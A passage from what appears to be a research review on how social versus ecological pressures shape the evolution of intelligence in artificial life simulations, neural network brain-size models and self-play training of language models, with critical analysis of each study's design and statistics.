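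Another test started with complex hosts instead of simple ones, using hosts and parasites that performed only EQU. Hosts quickly escaped by switching to simpler functions, and their complexity fell. But once they had exhausted the simpler functions, their complexity stabilized at about the same level as in the original runs with live parasites, well above the runs without parasites. The level of complexity that live parasites maintain therefore doesn't depend on starting from simple hosts.

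Complexity in this experiment has little to do with flexible intelligence. A host that performs EQU gets no larger reward than one that performs NOT, but fewer parasites can infect it. The host doesn't perceive parasites or respond to them during its life. The experiment provides good evidence that co-adaptation can make an evolved trait more complex, but testing whether it makes behaviour more intelligent requires a separate experiment.

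### Predators and barriers

In *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence*, Wagner, Zaman and colleagues (2013) let Avida organisms move around a grid of 251 × 251 cells. Each cell held up to one unit of food and took 100 updates to refill after a prey organism ate from it. An organism had to eat ten units before it could reproduce, which took a single instruction. It could evolve to use sensors that detected food, barriers and other organisms up to ten cells ahead. The first prey in each run moved at random and ignored their surroundings.

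Predators evolved from prey when a mutation added an instruction to attack, and they lived on 10 per cent of what their victims had eaten. Wagner and colleagues blocked this instruction in the runs without predators. They also varied the physical world by adding barriers in L-shaped pairs. Each treatment had 30 replicates and ran for two million updates, or about 19,500 prey generations. To keep prey numbers similar, the researchers capped the population at 700 in runs without predators, and in runs with predators they made attacks fail whenever there were fewer than 700 prey.

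The measure of behavioural intelligence was the share of executed instructions that used sensor information. It averaged 0.094 for prey that evolved with predators and 0.050 for prey that evolved without them (p = 0.005). Barriers had no detectable effect, whether their arms were 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells long.

The measure counts any use of sensor data, so a program that checks for predators at every step and turns away by reflex when it sees one would score highly. A program that looked once and then followed a remembered route might score lower. Wagner and colleagues therefore needed to show that the extra sensor use was useful, and they ran three further tests.

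Wagner and colleagues began with time-shift tests, which pit organisms from one point in a run against opponents from another. These tests are necessary because if predators and prey improve at the same rate, the number of successful attacks on current opponents stays constant, and it looks as if neither has changed. The tests showed that both sides had improved. When the researchers paired predators from the middle of each run with prey from every stage of the same run, the attack rate fell by about a third from the earliest prey to the latest. When they paired prey from the middle of the run with predators from every stage, the attack rate was higher for predators from later stages.

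Prey kept getting better at avoiding predators even when their use of sensors hardly changed, as in the second quarter of the run. Wagner and colleagues call this a strategy chase, in which prey move between strategies of similar complexity instead of building ever more complex ones. In 27 of the 30 populations with predators, prey ended up moving far more than any prey that had evolved alone. To get there, they seem to have passed through intermediate behaviour that worked less well than what came before or after it.

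Wagner and colleagues then blinded the prey to food by placing them in a world without predators and altering their sensors so that every search for food reported none. Prey that had evolved with predators for the full two million updates lost 9.8 per cent of their fitness, calculated as lifetime food intake divided by the time taken to reproduce, compared with about 1 per cent early in the same runs. Prey that had evolved without predators lost almost nothing at either stage, so they were barely using their sensors to find food. Blinding is more informative than counting sensor instructions because it shows whether the information improved fitness.

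Finally, the two kinds of prey competed in the same predator-free world, and the winner was the kind whose descendants were in the majority after 200 generations. The typical population that had evolved with predators won 23.5 of its 30 contests, while the typical population that had evolved without them won 7. Prey that had evolved without predators therefore lost at foraging even in the conditions they had evolved in. The gap widened when food regrew at a quarter of the original speed.

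Wagner and colleagues suggest that prey reused parts of their programs for sensing and fleeing predators to sense and approach food. This resembles the spillover that Humphrey proposed, although predators are not groupmates. Evolving to find food may also have helped prey avoid predators. In another experiment, prey that evolved without having to find food were somewhat worse at avoiding predators. Wagner and colleagues advise caution about this result because they had to change the simulated world substantially to obtain it.

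The predators in this experiment always evolved alongside the prey. No treatment used frozen or replayed predators, so the experiment can't show whether prey benefited from predators that adapted to them or would have evolved the same abilities against predators that never changed.

### Whether the barriers were a fair ecological treatment

Predators nearly doubled the use of sensor data while barriers had no effect, but this is weak evidence that social pressure matters more than ecological pressure, because the barriers were a very mild treatment. Even at their longest, all 25 pairs together covered less than 2 per cent of the grid, with gaps of 30 cells between them. Because food grew equally well in every cell, prey that bumped into a barrier could turn and eat elsewhere, and never had to get past it to reach something better.

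Food was also plentiful. Each of the grid's 63,001 cells could regrow 0.01 units per update, for a maximum of about 630 units. A prey generation took about 102 updates, so 700 prey needing 10 units each per generation required about 69 units per update (700 × 10 / 102), roughly a ninth of the maximum supply. Unless prey ate much more than they needed, most cells would have been full most of the time, and an organism walking blindly would have done well. The rules also prevented reproduction before the age of 100 updates, so a typical prey organism could hardly have bred any earlier.

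Better foraging must still have helped in the predator-free world, because the prey that had evolved with predators won the contests there. Yet prey living without predators did not evolve it in 19,500 generations. One possible reason is a fitness valley that predators seem to have pushed prey across. A harsher physical world might have done the same.

Of the six ecological settings described earlier, the barriers changed only the spatial layout. The map stayed the same throughout a run, only the organisms moved, and scarcity stayed low. A fairer ecological treatment would have put food in patches that shifted or ran out, giving prey a reason to search for it.

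Other Avida experiments show that a varied or changing non-living environment can have large effects. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) used no parasites or predators. Its environment switched between two states, each of which rewarded some logic functions and penalised others. After about 30,000 generations, the researchers took the most common genome in each population, generated every version with one or two changed instructions, and counted how many were perfectly adapted to the opposite state. The median count was at most 1 in a constant environment and about 45,800 in one that switched about every 30 generations. When the environment switched just as often but to a state picked at random from 64, the median was 16, not significantly different from a constant environment. The large increase depended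 on the changes repeating, which fits the earlier point that predictability affects what evolution can use.

Similarly, Zaman and colleagues had found that mutations that switched a host from one function to another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with live parasites as in hosts that had evolved alone. The two measures aren't identical, but both describe genomes a small step away from a useful alternative. Such genomes can also evolve without live opponents.

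*Ecological Opportunity and Necessity* (2022) offers a more direct comparison. In its Avida experiment, hosts evolved with or without live parasites and with different numbers of food resources. The total food supply stayed the same but was split into 1, 4, 10 or 20 resources, each of which hosts could obtain only by performing certain functions. Each combination had ten replicates. Parasites increased the diversity of functions in the host population when there was one resource, made no difference to it when there were four, and reduced diversity when there were 10 or 20. Hosts that evolved without parasites on four resources were about as diverse as hosts that evolved with parasites on one, so the physical environment could substitute for parasites in producing diversity.

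Hosts evolved far more complex functions with parasites than alone, and having more resources did not make up for the absence of parasites. This may be partly because the experimenters deliberately spread easy and hard functions evenly across the resources. With four resources, a host could use any of them by performing one of the four easiest functions, so it had little reason to evolve difficult ones. The analysis of diversity and complexity also left out runs in which the parasites died out, which may have been the runs in which hosts had escaped most successfully. Even so, an experiment with several levels of ecological pressure is much more informative than one with barriers that organisms can ignore, because it can show that the effect of one pressure depends on the level of another.

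### World size and population size

Adding agents to a world, or enlarging the world to make room for them, may change the outcome for reasons unrelated to ecological or social pressure. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues studied this in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), using populations of more than 60,000 agents on grids of up to 1,024 × 1,024 cells. Each agent had its own neural network, usually with about 22,000 weights. As in Avida, there was no reward. Agents that gathered enough resources produced an offspring with slightly altered weights, and agents that ran out of resources died.

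The agents needed water, energy and biomass, the material from which they made offspring. In the main experiment, the world was a beach, with water on one side and dry land on the other. Agents that wandered inland usually died there, leaving their biomass on the land. Over time, these deaths moved most of the biomass out of the water, and the population there shrank. Agents could recover the biomass by walking inland, eating, and returning to the water before they died of thirst. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining, and they recorded it whenever the free biomass on land fell by at least 10 per cent from its peak.

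Mining depended on the size of the world and on a compass that showed agents which way they were facing. With a compass, mining evolved in all four runs at each of the three largest sizes, in three of four on a 128 × 128 grid, and in two of four on a 64 × 64 grid, where three of the four populations died out. To measure the effect of size more precisely, Bejjani and colleagues compared 192 runs on 512 × 512 and 128 × 128 grids. At any given time, surviving populations were dying out at about 25 times the rate in the smaller world as in the larger one. Mining appeared about six times as fast in the larger world, and about 35 times as fast with a compass as without.

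Mining doesn't require planning, even though it looks like a planned expedition. The networks had no memory, so each action depended only on what the agent sensed at that moment, including how much water it was carrying. A rule such as "head inland when full of water and back when low" would be enough. Bejjani and colleagues suspect that agents with a compass did well on an island because walking straight east or west always led back to water. Around a lake, where no such simple rule works, two of four populations died out.

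A larger world has more space, food and agents, any of which could contribute to the effect of size. The starting population wasn't a cause. On a 256 × 256 beach, populations that began with 128 agents evolved mining as often as those that began with 8,192, because all of them grew or shrank to a similar number within 50,000 steps. But when Bejjani and colleagues increased the initial share of cells with biomass from 1/16 to 1/2, the average peak population rose from about 1,600 to about 5,400, and mining became more reliable. This suggests that the number of agents the world can sustain is important, although extra food also makes life easier for each agent.

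They also checked whether a large world behaves like the average of many small ones. Four runs on a 512 × 512 grid together have the same area and starting population as 64 runs on a 128 × 128 grid. Mining evolved in all four large worlds, but it was unreliable in the small ones, where many populations died out. This rules out simple averaging, but the difference may still arise because a larger population produces more mutants, as Bejjani and colleagues also mention. A single lineage that discovers mining can then spread through a connected world, whereas a lineage in one small world cannot reach the other 63. Aaron Walsman, who led the project, told John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, that larger populations are also less likely to be wiped out early and have more time to recover.

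In another set of runs, agents could attack and kill one another, and some could see the cells around them. On the 512 × 512 grid, populations with vision averaged about 16,300 agents, compared with 7,300 for blind ones. Sighted agents attacked less often, but about 75 per cent of their attacks killed another agent, compared with 38 per cent for blind agents. Bejjani and colleagues interpret this as a sign of specialised predation, but warn that blind agents sometimes crowded together, where even a random attack is likely to hit another agent. These experiments also didn't compare social with ecological pressure, since vision helped agents find both food and victims.

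In an experiment on ecological or social pressure, a failure in a small world may be weak evidence about the pressure being tested. Bejjani and colleagues found that populations with larger, three-layer networks died out in half of the runs on a 256 × 256 grid but reliably survived and mined on a 512 × 512 grid. An experimenter who had tried only the smaller grid might have concluded that these networks were unsuitable.

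### A world too simple for social information

A world can also be too easy. In *Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents*, Charterton, Borg and Ekárt (2026) studied when agents evolve to use information from others. Between 30 and 70 agents searched for food in an area of 800 × 600 pixels that also contained poison. Each agent carried a beacon whose brightness reflected its energy and faded with distance, so a bright beacon could reveal where a successful forager was. The agents' neural networks evolved through NEAT, a neuroevolution method that changes both weights and structure.

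Charterton and colleagues varied the networks' inputs. Some networks got only direct information, such as the position of the nearest item, some got only social information from the brightest beacon, and some got both. Across 20,000 runs, the researchers counted how often a population produced an agent that reached a set fitness score within 120 generations. Populations with only direct information succeeded most often, those with both kinds came second, and those with only social information almost never succeeded. None of 50 social-only runs reached the score, even with 1,000 generations.

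Agents could do well by heading for the nearest item. Among the successful runs with direct information alone, 9 to 11 per cent had succeeded in the first generation, before any selection. The successful first-generation networks that Charterton and colleagues examined simply connected the position of the nearest item to the two outputs that controlled movement. Within each group, the networks with the fewest inputs did best, because extra inputs mainly added connections that had to evolve correctly. The most successful agents overall received only the nearest item's position, so they couldn't tell whether it was food or poison.

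This is not evidence that social information is useless in general. The agents ignored one another when they met, they had no control over their beacons, and the beacons added no useful information once they could see the nearest item. Charterton and colleagues propose making the task harder by placing food in clusters, varying its availability by season, and letting agents choose whether to eat an item. Clusters seem especially promising because a well-fed neighbour could reveal a patch that is out of sight. An experimenter can also test in advance whether a world is too easy by running a few hundred random networks in it. If some of them already reach the target score, there is little selection pressure for anything more sophisticated.

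## Letting brain size evolve when neurons cost energy

Biologists usually compare species by brain size, and researchers can similarly compare neural networks by size. Mutations add and remove parts of a network, each part carries a penalty, and the experimenter measures the size at which networks settle under different pressures. Researchers have tested social and ecological pressure in separate experiments, and have compared the two in one mathematical model of the human brain.

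### Why neurons need a price

McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, note that the human brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight but uses 20 per cent of the body's oxygen. In a simulated neural network, a spare node uses no energy unless the experimenter makes it do so. Useless nodes can therefore pile up, and the network's final size may reflect little more than how often mutation adds them. This may have happened in half of the runs in Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke's *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025). Mutation could add nodes but could remove them only after they had lost their connections, and when nodes used no energy, networks kept growing in every environment.

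When each unit uses energy, a network stops growing once the next unit would bring in less food than it uses. Suppose the first unit earns an agent 4 extra food items per lifetime, the second 2, the third 1 and the fourth 0.5, and each uses energy worth 0.8 items. The network should settle at three units. If a change in the world makes the fourth unit worth 1 item, it should settle at four. Network size therefore depends on how much the next unit helps, not on how hard the world is overall, and networks stay small in a world so difficult that extra units don't help.

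The brain size that evolves also depends on how much energy each unit uses. At 0.4 items per unit, the original world would already support four units. An evolved size therefore means little by itself, and experimenters should compare conditions with the same energy use per unit, ideally at several levels.

### Networks that play cooperation games

McNally and colleagues tested whether deciding when to cooperate favours larger networks. Each network received its own and its opponent's payoffs from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. It could have up to ten cognitive nodes, which did the computing, and up to ten context nodes, each of which stored the last state of a cognitive node and fed it back in the next round. The researchers measured intelligence as the total number of these nodes. A network with none of them repeated its inherited first move.

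The networks played one of two games over repeated rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got 6 points each and two defectors got 2 each, while a defector facing a cooperator got 7 and the cooperator got 1. In the snowdrift game, the corresponding payoffs were 5, 1, 8 and 2. The best reply to a defector is to defect in the prisoner's dilemma but to cooperate in the snowdrift game. Each of the 50 networks in a population played all the others. A network's chance of reproducing was proportional to its fitness, which was its average payoff per round minus a penalty for its nodes. Each game had ten replicates of 50,000 generations.

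To find out when selection favoured larger networks, McNally and colleagues calculated the covariance between fitness w and node count n in each generation:

Cov(w, n) = average of (w − w̄)(n − n̄)

Here w̄ and n̄ are the population averages. For example, four networks with 0, 2, 4 and 6 nodes might earn payoffs of 2, 3, 3 and 4. Before any penalty, the covariance is (3 + 0 + 0 + 3)/4 = 1.5. A penalty of 0.1 per node lowers the fitnesses to 2, 2.8, 2.6 and 3.4, and the covariance to 1. Dividing this by the average fitness of 2.7 shows that selection should raise the average number of nodes by about 0.37 in one generation. At a penalty of 0.3 per node the covariance is zero, so selection no longer favours larger networks, even though they earn higher payoffs before the penalty.

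Selection for larger networks peaked as cooperation rose above the level expected if players met only once. That level is zero in the prisoner's dilemma and was 23 per cent in these snowdrift simulations. During this rise, a network does well if it cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, which requires tracking what the opponent does. Once cooperation is common, a network that always cooperates can do well without using energy on any nodes. Such networks spread, defectors exploit them, and cooperation collapses again. An experimenter who recorded only the final network size would miss these cycles.

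Responsive strategies could also strengthen selection for larger networks. Some networks resembled tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, and others resembled Pavlov, which repeats a move that scored well. In the snowdrift game, selection for larger networks was stronger when either type was more common, with rank correlations of 0.20 for tit-for-tat and 0.24 for Pavlov. In the prisoner's dilemma, this held only when at least half of all moves were cooperative, but the correlations were then higher, at 0.55 and 0.32. McNally and colleagues call this a Machiavellian arms race, in which complex strategies select for other complex strategies that can outwit them. For example, some networks cooperated at first and then switched to defection, while others learned to stop cooperating with opponents that always defected.

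A positive covariance shows that larger networks left more offspring, but not that their extra nodes did anything useful. In a small asexual population, a lineage could spread because of one good connection weight and carry several idle nodes with it. Removing nodes one at a time and replaying the games would show which ones improved play enough to justify the energy they used.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment had no ecological condition. It shows that social dilemmas can select for larger networks, but not that they do so more strongly than a difficult physical world. A network choosing between two food sources whose yields kept switching might need just as much memory. The opponents also evolved throughout every run. Without frozen or replayed opponents, like the parasites in Zaman and colleagues' experiment, the experiment can't separate the effect of opponents adapting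 to the networks from the effect of simply facing varied opponents.

### Seasons in a world without other agents

Heesom-Green and colleagues instead varied the physical world and left out other agents. Each agent moved around a 20 × 20 grid with ten edible and ten poisonous items, and saw the colours of the cells in a 9 × 9 window. An episode lasted 100 steps and contained one, two, three or four seasons of equal length, each with its own colours for edible and poisonous food. In every generation, 150 agents trained for 1,000 episodes by reinforcement learning, and the best 15 became parents. Offspring inherited the structure and starting weights of their parents' networks, but nothing their parents had learned.

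The reward was +1 for edible food, −1 for poison and −0.01 for each step. In the runs with an energy cost, the researchers multiplied the step penalty by the network's size relative to its starting size. Size was the number of connections plus non-input nodes, and it started at 254. Each combination of seasons and energy cost had 20 replicates of 400 generations.

When neurons required no energy, the number of seasons had no significant effect on network size. When they required energy, more seasons led to smaller networks (rank correlation ρ = −0.43, on a scale from −1 to 1). Networks in the four-season world grew for about 150 generations and then shrank, ending up significantly smaller than those in worlds with one or two seasons. The energy requirement made networks smaller in all four worlds with no detectable loss of food, so much of the growth without it was probably surplus.

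Heesom-Green and colleagues take this as evidence against the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which holds that large brains evolved to help animals cope with change. They favour the expensive brain hypothesis, which holds that a brain can grow only if the animal takes in more energy or spends less on something else. Agents ate less in the seasonal worlds. Their net intake, edible items minus poisonous ones, was 3.6 items lower with four seasons than with one. A statistical analysis linked each lost item to about 14.5 fewer connections and nodes, or about 52 fewer in total for the four-season world.

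But a food shortage could not limit a network's size in this simulation. Agents had no energy store and couldn't starve. The penalty for each connection or node was 1/254 of a food item per episode, no matter how much the agent ate, so 50 extra connections carried a penalty of about a fifth of an item. Agents competed only with others in the same world, so a drop in everyone's intake would not have changed which of them reproduced. The smaller networks therefore suggest that extra connections were worth less in the four-season world, not that agents there had too little food to support them. An experiment in which agents can run out of energy would test the expensive brain hypothesis more directly, but it would have to allow for differences in lifespan. Heesom-Green and colleagues left starvation out because in an earlier robot experiment by Hallauer and Nitschke, agents that had to use energy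 died sooner and so had less time to do the task.

The seasons also didn't require much flexibility. Within a run, each colour was either always edible or always poisonous, so an agent could succeed with one fixed rule for all the colours, without knowing which season it was. The seasons came in the same order in every episode, but the networks couldn't have used this to anticipate a change, because they were feedforward and kept no memory from one step to the next. Adding seasons mostly added colours to tell apart and cut the practice on each set of colours from 100,000 steps to 25,000. This alone could explain why agents ate less.

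A better test of the cognitive buffer hypothesis would give the networks memory and let the same colour be edible in one season and poisonous in another. Heesom-Green and colleagues report that they are already testing networks with memory.

They also ran a control that other studies of network size could adopt. In 20 extra runs, they assigned fitness at random to show how networks change through mutation and chance alone. They measured structural complexity as the balance between specialised clusters of nodes and efficient communication across the whole network. Networks in the random runs were about as complex as networks of the same size that had evolved to find food, so the apparent increase in complexity was probably a side effect of growth.

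### Robot teams and pairs with small brains

Nagar, Furman and Nitschke (2019) evolved controllers for teams of simulated robots in *The Cost of Big Brains in Groups* to find out when complex networks evolve without making the team less effective. Heesom-Green and colleagues cite the paper among studies of whether penalizing complexity leads to more efficient controllers.

Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and colleagues (2021), in *Shrunken Social Brains?*, fixed network size instead of letting it evolve. They compared pairs of two-neuron agents with solitary three-neuron agents, using ten runs per condition. The agents had no task, and selection directly favoured neural entropy, a measure of how varied a network's activity is. The pairs did not differ significantly from the solitary agents (p = 0.79), which the researchers interpret as a sign that interaction can make up for a smaller brain. With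 only ten runs per condition, however, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

The solitary agents also received no input, while each member of a pair could hear the other. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, agents reached high complexity next to a partner that did not respond to them, so the richer input may matter more than the interaction. The study still supports the researchers' warning against judging cognitive ability by brain size, because the activity of the same small network depended heavily on what it was connected to.

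### An energy budget for the human brain

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, combined ecological and social pressures in one model that predicts brain size in kilograms. The model, which contains no neural networks, tracks how a female gets and spends energy from birth to menopause and finds the pattern of growth that evolution should favour.

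Her body consists of brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. Part of her energy maintains this tissue, and the rest goes to growth. Maintaining a kilogram of brain takes 313 megajoules a year, about ten times as much as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue, according to the parameter values in González-Forero's *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024). But the brain also learns and remembers skills that bring in more energy. Genes control how much each tissue grows at each age. The model looks for a stable growth strategy, meaning that when everyone follows it, no rare mutant with a different strategy can leave more offspring.

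Skills help with four types of challenge. Leaving aside help from the mother, which fades with age, the chance of success at a challenge is

c / (c + d)

where c is competence, which rises with skill, and d is difficulty. The average over the four types, weighted by how often each occurs, determines how efficiently she gets energy.

| Challenge | Skills that count towards c | What sets d | Effect on brain size | Share in the best fit for *Homo sapiens* |
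|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Her own | The environment | Increases it | 60% |
| Cooperative | Her own and a partner's | The environment | Reduces it | 30% |
| Competition between individuals | Her own | A rival's skill | Increases or reduces it, depending on how quickly the returns from learning diminish | 0% |
| Competition between groups | Her own and a partner's | The skills of two rivals | Usually reduces it | 10% |

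The formula shows why competition might not produce stable large brains. If the environment fixes d at 1, raising c from 1 to 3 permanently increases the success rate from 50 to 75 per cent. A mutant with a c of 3 also wins 75 per cent of the time at first, when its rivals are still at 1. But once the whole population has reached 3, everyone is back at 50 per cent, with a larger brain that uses more energy. In some runs with frequent competition, brain size cycled or collapsed because individuals did better by reproducing early than by growing a brain. Cooperation reduces brain size because an individual can rely on her partner's skill instead of spending energy on her own.

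In this model, the only real difference between ecological and social challenges is that partners and rivals evolve, which makes them live agents.

González-Forero and Gardner estimated the shares by finding the combination that best matched the brain and body mass of an adult human female, about 1.3 and 50 kilograms. The shares describe how often each challenge occurs, not how much each contributed to brain growth, so they don't imply that ecology explains 60 per cent of the human brain and social life the other 40. In the model, the cooperative and group challenges reduce brain size, and ecological challenges alone would produce an even larger brain.

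The precision of these numbers is also misleading. The search adjusted three shares (the fourth is whatever remains) to match two measurements. González-Forero and Gardner had already set several other parameters, such as the energy that memory uses, to values that gave realistic human growth in a world with only ecological challenges. The search therefore began from a model in which ecological challenges alone could already produce brains and bodies about as large as those of Neanderthals, which were larger than ours. It would be fairer to re-estimate the uncertain parameters for every mix of challenges and report the full range of mixes that fit.

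Besides the two measurements, the model reproduces other human traits, including the approximate timing of childhood and adolescence. It produces human-sized brains only if learning keeps bringing large benefits as skill increases. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have made this possible, because people could keep learning from what others already knew.

### Objections and later versions

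McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, points out that this suggestion remains speculative because the model doesn't represent culture explicitly. He praises the method for making precise predictions that data can contradict, but warns that some results are sensitive to details such as how skill translates into reproductive success. He also notes that a model of humans alone doesn't clearly apply to other species.

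Other researchers objected in Medical Xpress' *Can simulating evolution on a computer explain our enormous brains?*. Robert Barton, an evolutionary anthropologist, thought that too little is known to build an accurate model, and that different forces probably acted at different times. Susanne Shultz, an evolutionary biologist, rejected the division into separate ecological and social challenges and thought the results fitted a "socio-ecological" brain better. Her view seems right about the best-fitting mix, which includes both, although in the model only the ecological challenges favour larger brains. Dunbar objected that the model treats social life as cooperation, when the real problem is coordination, and that cooperation results from living in groups rather than causing it.

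Dunbar's objection matters because other ways of modelling cooperation can reverse the result. In Gavrilets's *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (2015), groups either tackle a problem set by nature or compete with other groups. The evolving trait is collaborative ability, which carries a fitness penalty but determines how much a group achieves with a given effort from its members. It evolved under a much wider range of conditions when groups competed. When groups faced nature, it usually stayed near its starting level because members left the work to others. Competing groups must outdo their rivals and may die out if they lose, so there is always pressure to contribute more.

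Cost also determines the outcome in Gavrilets's model. He derives that competition between groups of n members favours greater collaborative ability only if its cost s is below ln(n)/(n − 1), which is about 0.30 for groups of eight. In his simulations with groups of that size, high collaborative ability evolved at a cost of 0.2 but not at 0.4. The two models don't directly contradict each other, because his concerns the ability to work together and the other concerns a general skill at getting energy. But they show that a finding about "social pressure" may depend on which ability can evolve and on whether groups can go extinct.

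González-Forero's 2024 version is the simulation mentioned earlier in which brains grow as a by-product of selection on fertility. It follows evolution step by step instead of calculating only the endpoint. Selection acts directly only on the number of mature ovarian follicles. Brain expansion still requires a challenging ecology and learning that keeps bringing benefits. Under these conditions, mutations that increase follicle numbers late in development also tend to increase brain size, so the brain expands.

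This follows partly from the model's assumptions. Survival is constant and fertility depends only on follicles, so no other trait can be under direct selection. A larger brain can still help indirectly by supplying energy for reproduction. Most evolved networks likewise benefit from extra neurons only through the food or points those neurons help to earn. Less obviously, the outcome also depends on the starting point. In the human scenario, brain size can collapse instead of growing if the ancestors have small bodies.

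González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared this version with fossils. It matches the general course of brain growth in *Homo sapiens*, but its Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* reach their typical brain sizes too early. Its predicted brain size for *Homo habilis* varies between 400 and almost 1,000 grams, a wider range than the fossils show. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles know of little evidence that could test the estimated shares of each challenge. But a run now takes three or four minutes instead of three or four days, so researchers can compare many versions of the model, including ones that model social life differently.

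### What network size can show about planning

McNally and colleagues point out that their node count measures the potential for complex behaviour, not how sensible the behaviour is. Their networks needed memory to reciprocate, but tit-for-tat requires only remembering the last move, not imagining future ones. Networks like those of Heesom-Green and colleagues keep nothing from one step to the next, so they could not carry out a stored plan, however large they grew.

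Hubinger and colleagues' argument about compression suggests how network size might change as an experimenter adds mazes. Suppose that memorising a route takes 5 units per maze, while a general route-finding procedure takes 200 units for any number of mazes. Memorising 10 mazes takes only 50 units, but memorising 100 takes 500, so a penalty on units would then favour the general procedure. As the number of mazes increases, network size should rise to 200 units and then level off. If the agents also succeed in mazes they have never seen, this pattern would suggest that they have stopped memorising, but it would not show that they plan, because a simple rule such as following the left-hand wall also works in many mazes and takes very few units.

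The type of energy penalty can influence which solution evolves. A planner that reuses one small circuit to examine many possible actions incurs a small penalty if it is charged per unit, but a large one if it is charged per computation. Charging per computation therefore favours reflexes, as Hubinger and colleagues expect of penalties on computing time. Real brains use energy both to maintain neurons and to use them. To test whether a pressure favours planning, an experimenter could therefore run each condition with both kinds of penalty, then probe the evolved networks for signs of planning.

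## Training agents against fixed or adapting opponents

Zaman and colleagues' hosts became most complex when their parasites could evolve in response. Reinforcement learning researchers can run a similar comparison by training one learner through self-play and an identical one against a fixed opponent, then testing both on tasks neither has seen. The unseen tasks are essential because a good score against the training opponent may only mean that the learner has found that opponent's weaknesses.

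The comparison tests an argument from *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019). An agent alone in a fixed world has nothing left to learn once it has found the best strategy. When other agents learn too, each new strategy changes the problem that the others face, so the group generates its own sequence of challenges, called an autocurriculum.

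Leibo and colleagues give the example of a solitary player who has to surround territory with black stones on a 19 × 19 board. The best solution is to line the edge, and after finding it the player has nothing more to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the game into Go, where each player's improvement gives the other a new problem to solve. Leibo and colleagues see the same feedback in Humphrey's hypothesis, in which clever group members create a need for still cleverer ones. They also warn that an autocurriculum can repeat itself. In rock-paper-scissors, two learners can cycle through the same three strategies forever, and a learner that forgets how to beat an old strategy allows it to return.

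### Language models trained on small games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the argument on language models. The models played tic-tac-toe, a bargaining game and Kuhn Poker, a betting game with three cards. The same model played both sides, wrote out its reasoning before each move, and received a reward only at the end of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw). Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight benchmarks, mostly maths and science questions, none of which appeared in training.

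Self-play on several games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. A copy trained instead to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model reached 39.7. Self-play on Kuhn Poker alone raised the score to 43.4, so most of the gain didn't depend on having several games. Some other models gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 23.9 to 25.9 per cent, and a model already trained on reasoning problems went from 60.4 to 61.8.

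To test whether the adapting opponent mattered, Liu and colleagues replaced it with a player that moved at random or with one of two fixed language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Training against the random player collapsed. Training against the fixed language models brought some early improvement, which then levelled off, and training against Gemini raised the benchmark scores less than self-play did. This is the study's best evidence that self-play helped.

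Liu and colleagues also compared win rates during training:

| Training step | Win rate against Gemini, when trained against Gemini | Win rate in self-play, against a copy from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

They interpret the win rate's rise to 62.5 per cent as a sign that the model was exploiting a fixed opponent, and the steady rate in self-play as a sign that it was still learning. But a model that was getting better at the game would also win more often. The rise would point to exploitation only if the model also did badly against other opponents.

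Part of the rise may have an even simpler cause, since a model that starts by losing every game may improve a lot just by learning to make legal moves. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), an untrained small language model forfeited 121 of its 160 games by making illegal or unreadable moves, while the trained version forfeited none of 154.

### Why self-play win rates stay near 50 per cent

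Suppose that a player beats an exact copy of itself with probability v when it moves first, counting a draw as half a win. When it moves second, the copy has the first move and wins with probability v, so the player wins with probability 1 − v. Averaged over the two seats, its win rate is

(v + (1 − v)) / 2 = 1/2

A player matched against a copy of itself wins about half its games, whether it is a grandmaster, a beginner or a program that moves at random. We therefore can't tell from a self-play win rate of 50 per cent whether an agent has learned anything.

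The current model differs slightly from its copy of 16 steps earlier, so its win rate against that copy can give a little information. Suppose the model always wins 51 per cent of these games, which is odds of about 1.04 to 1. Training for 384 steps contains 24 of these 16-step intervals. If the odds multiply across intervals, as chess ratings assume, the final model would beat the first with odds of about 2.6 to 1, or 72 per cent of the time. But a model that cycled through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, could also keep beating its recent self without improving. And with 400 games per measurement, chance alone would often produce 51 per cent. It is more informative to play the final model against outsiders and against much older versions of itself, as in Wagner and colleagues' time-shift tests.

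Evenly matched games can help training. A model that loses every game gets a reward of −1 whatever it does, so the reward doesn't distinguish good moves from bad ones. If p is the probability of winning and there are no draws, the variance of the reward is 4p(1 − p). This is four times the quantity that *Dreaming in Code* uses to choose levels, so it also peaks at p = 0.5. The model trained against Gemini started at p = 0, where the variance is zero, while self-play stayed near p = 0.5. Self-play may have done better because it supplied opponents of the right strength, which a series of frozen opponents could also do.

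Self-play can also fail for technical reasons. The same network plays both sides, and one side often has an advantage, so Liu and colleagues compared each result with the average for that side. When they left out this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning and their maths scores fell from 35 to 12 per cent. An experimenter who used only the uncorrected algorithm might have concluded that training against adapting opponents is harmful.

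Skills learned against a fixed opponent can carry over to other tasks. In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion weights on tic-tac-toe against a fixed, larger model. Its average score on four general benchmarks rose from 53.4 to 56.3 per cent. This doesn't show that a fixed opponent is as good as self-play.

### Better at the training game, worse at some others

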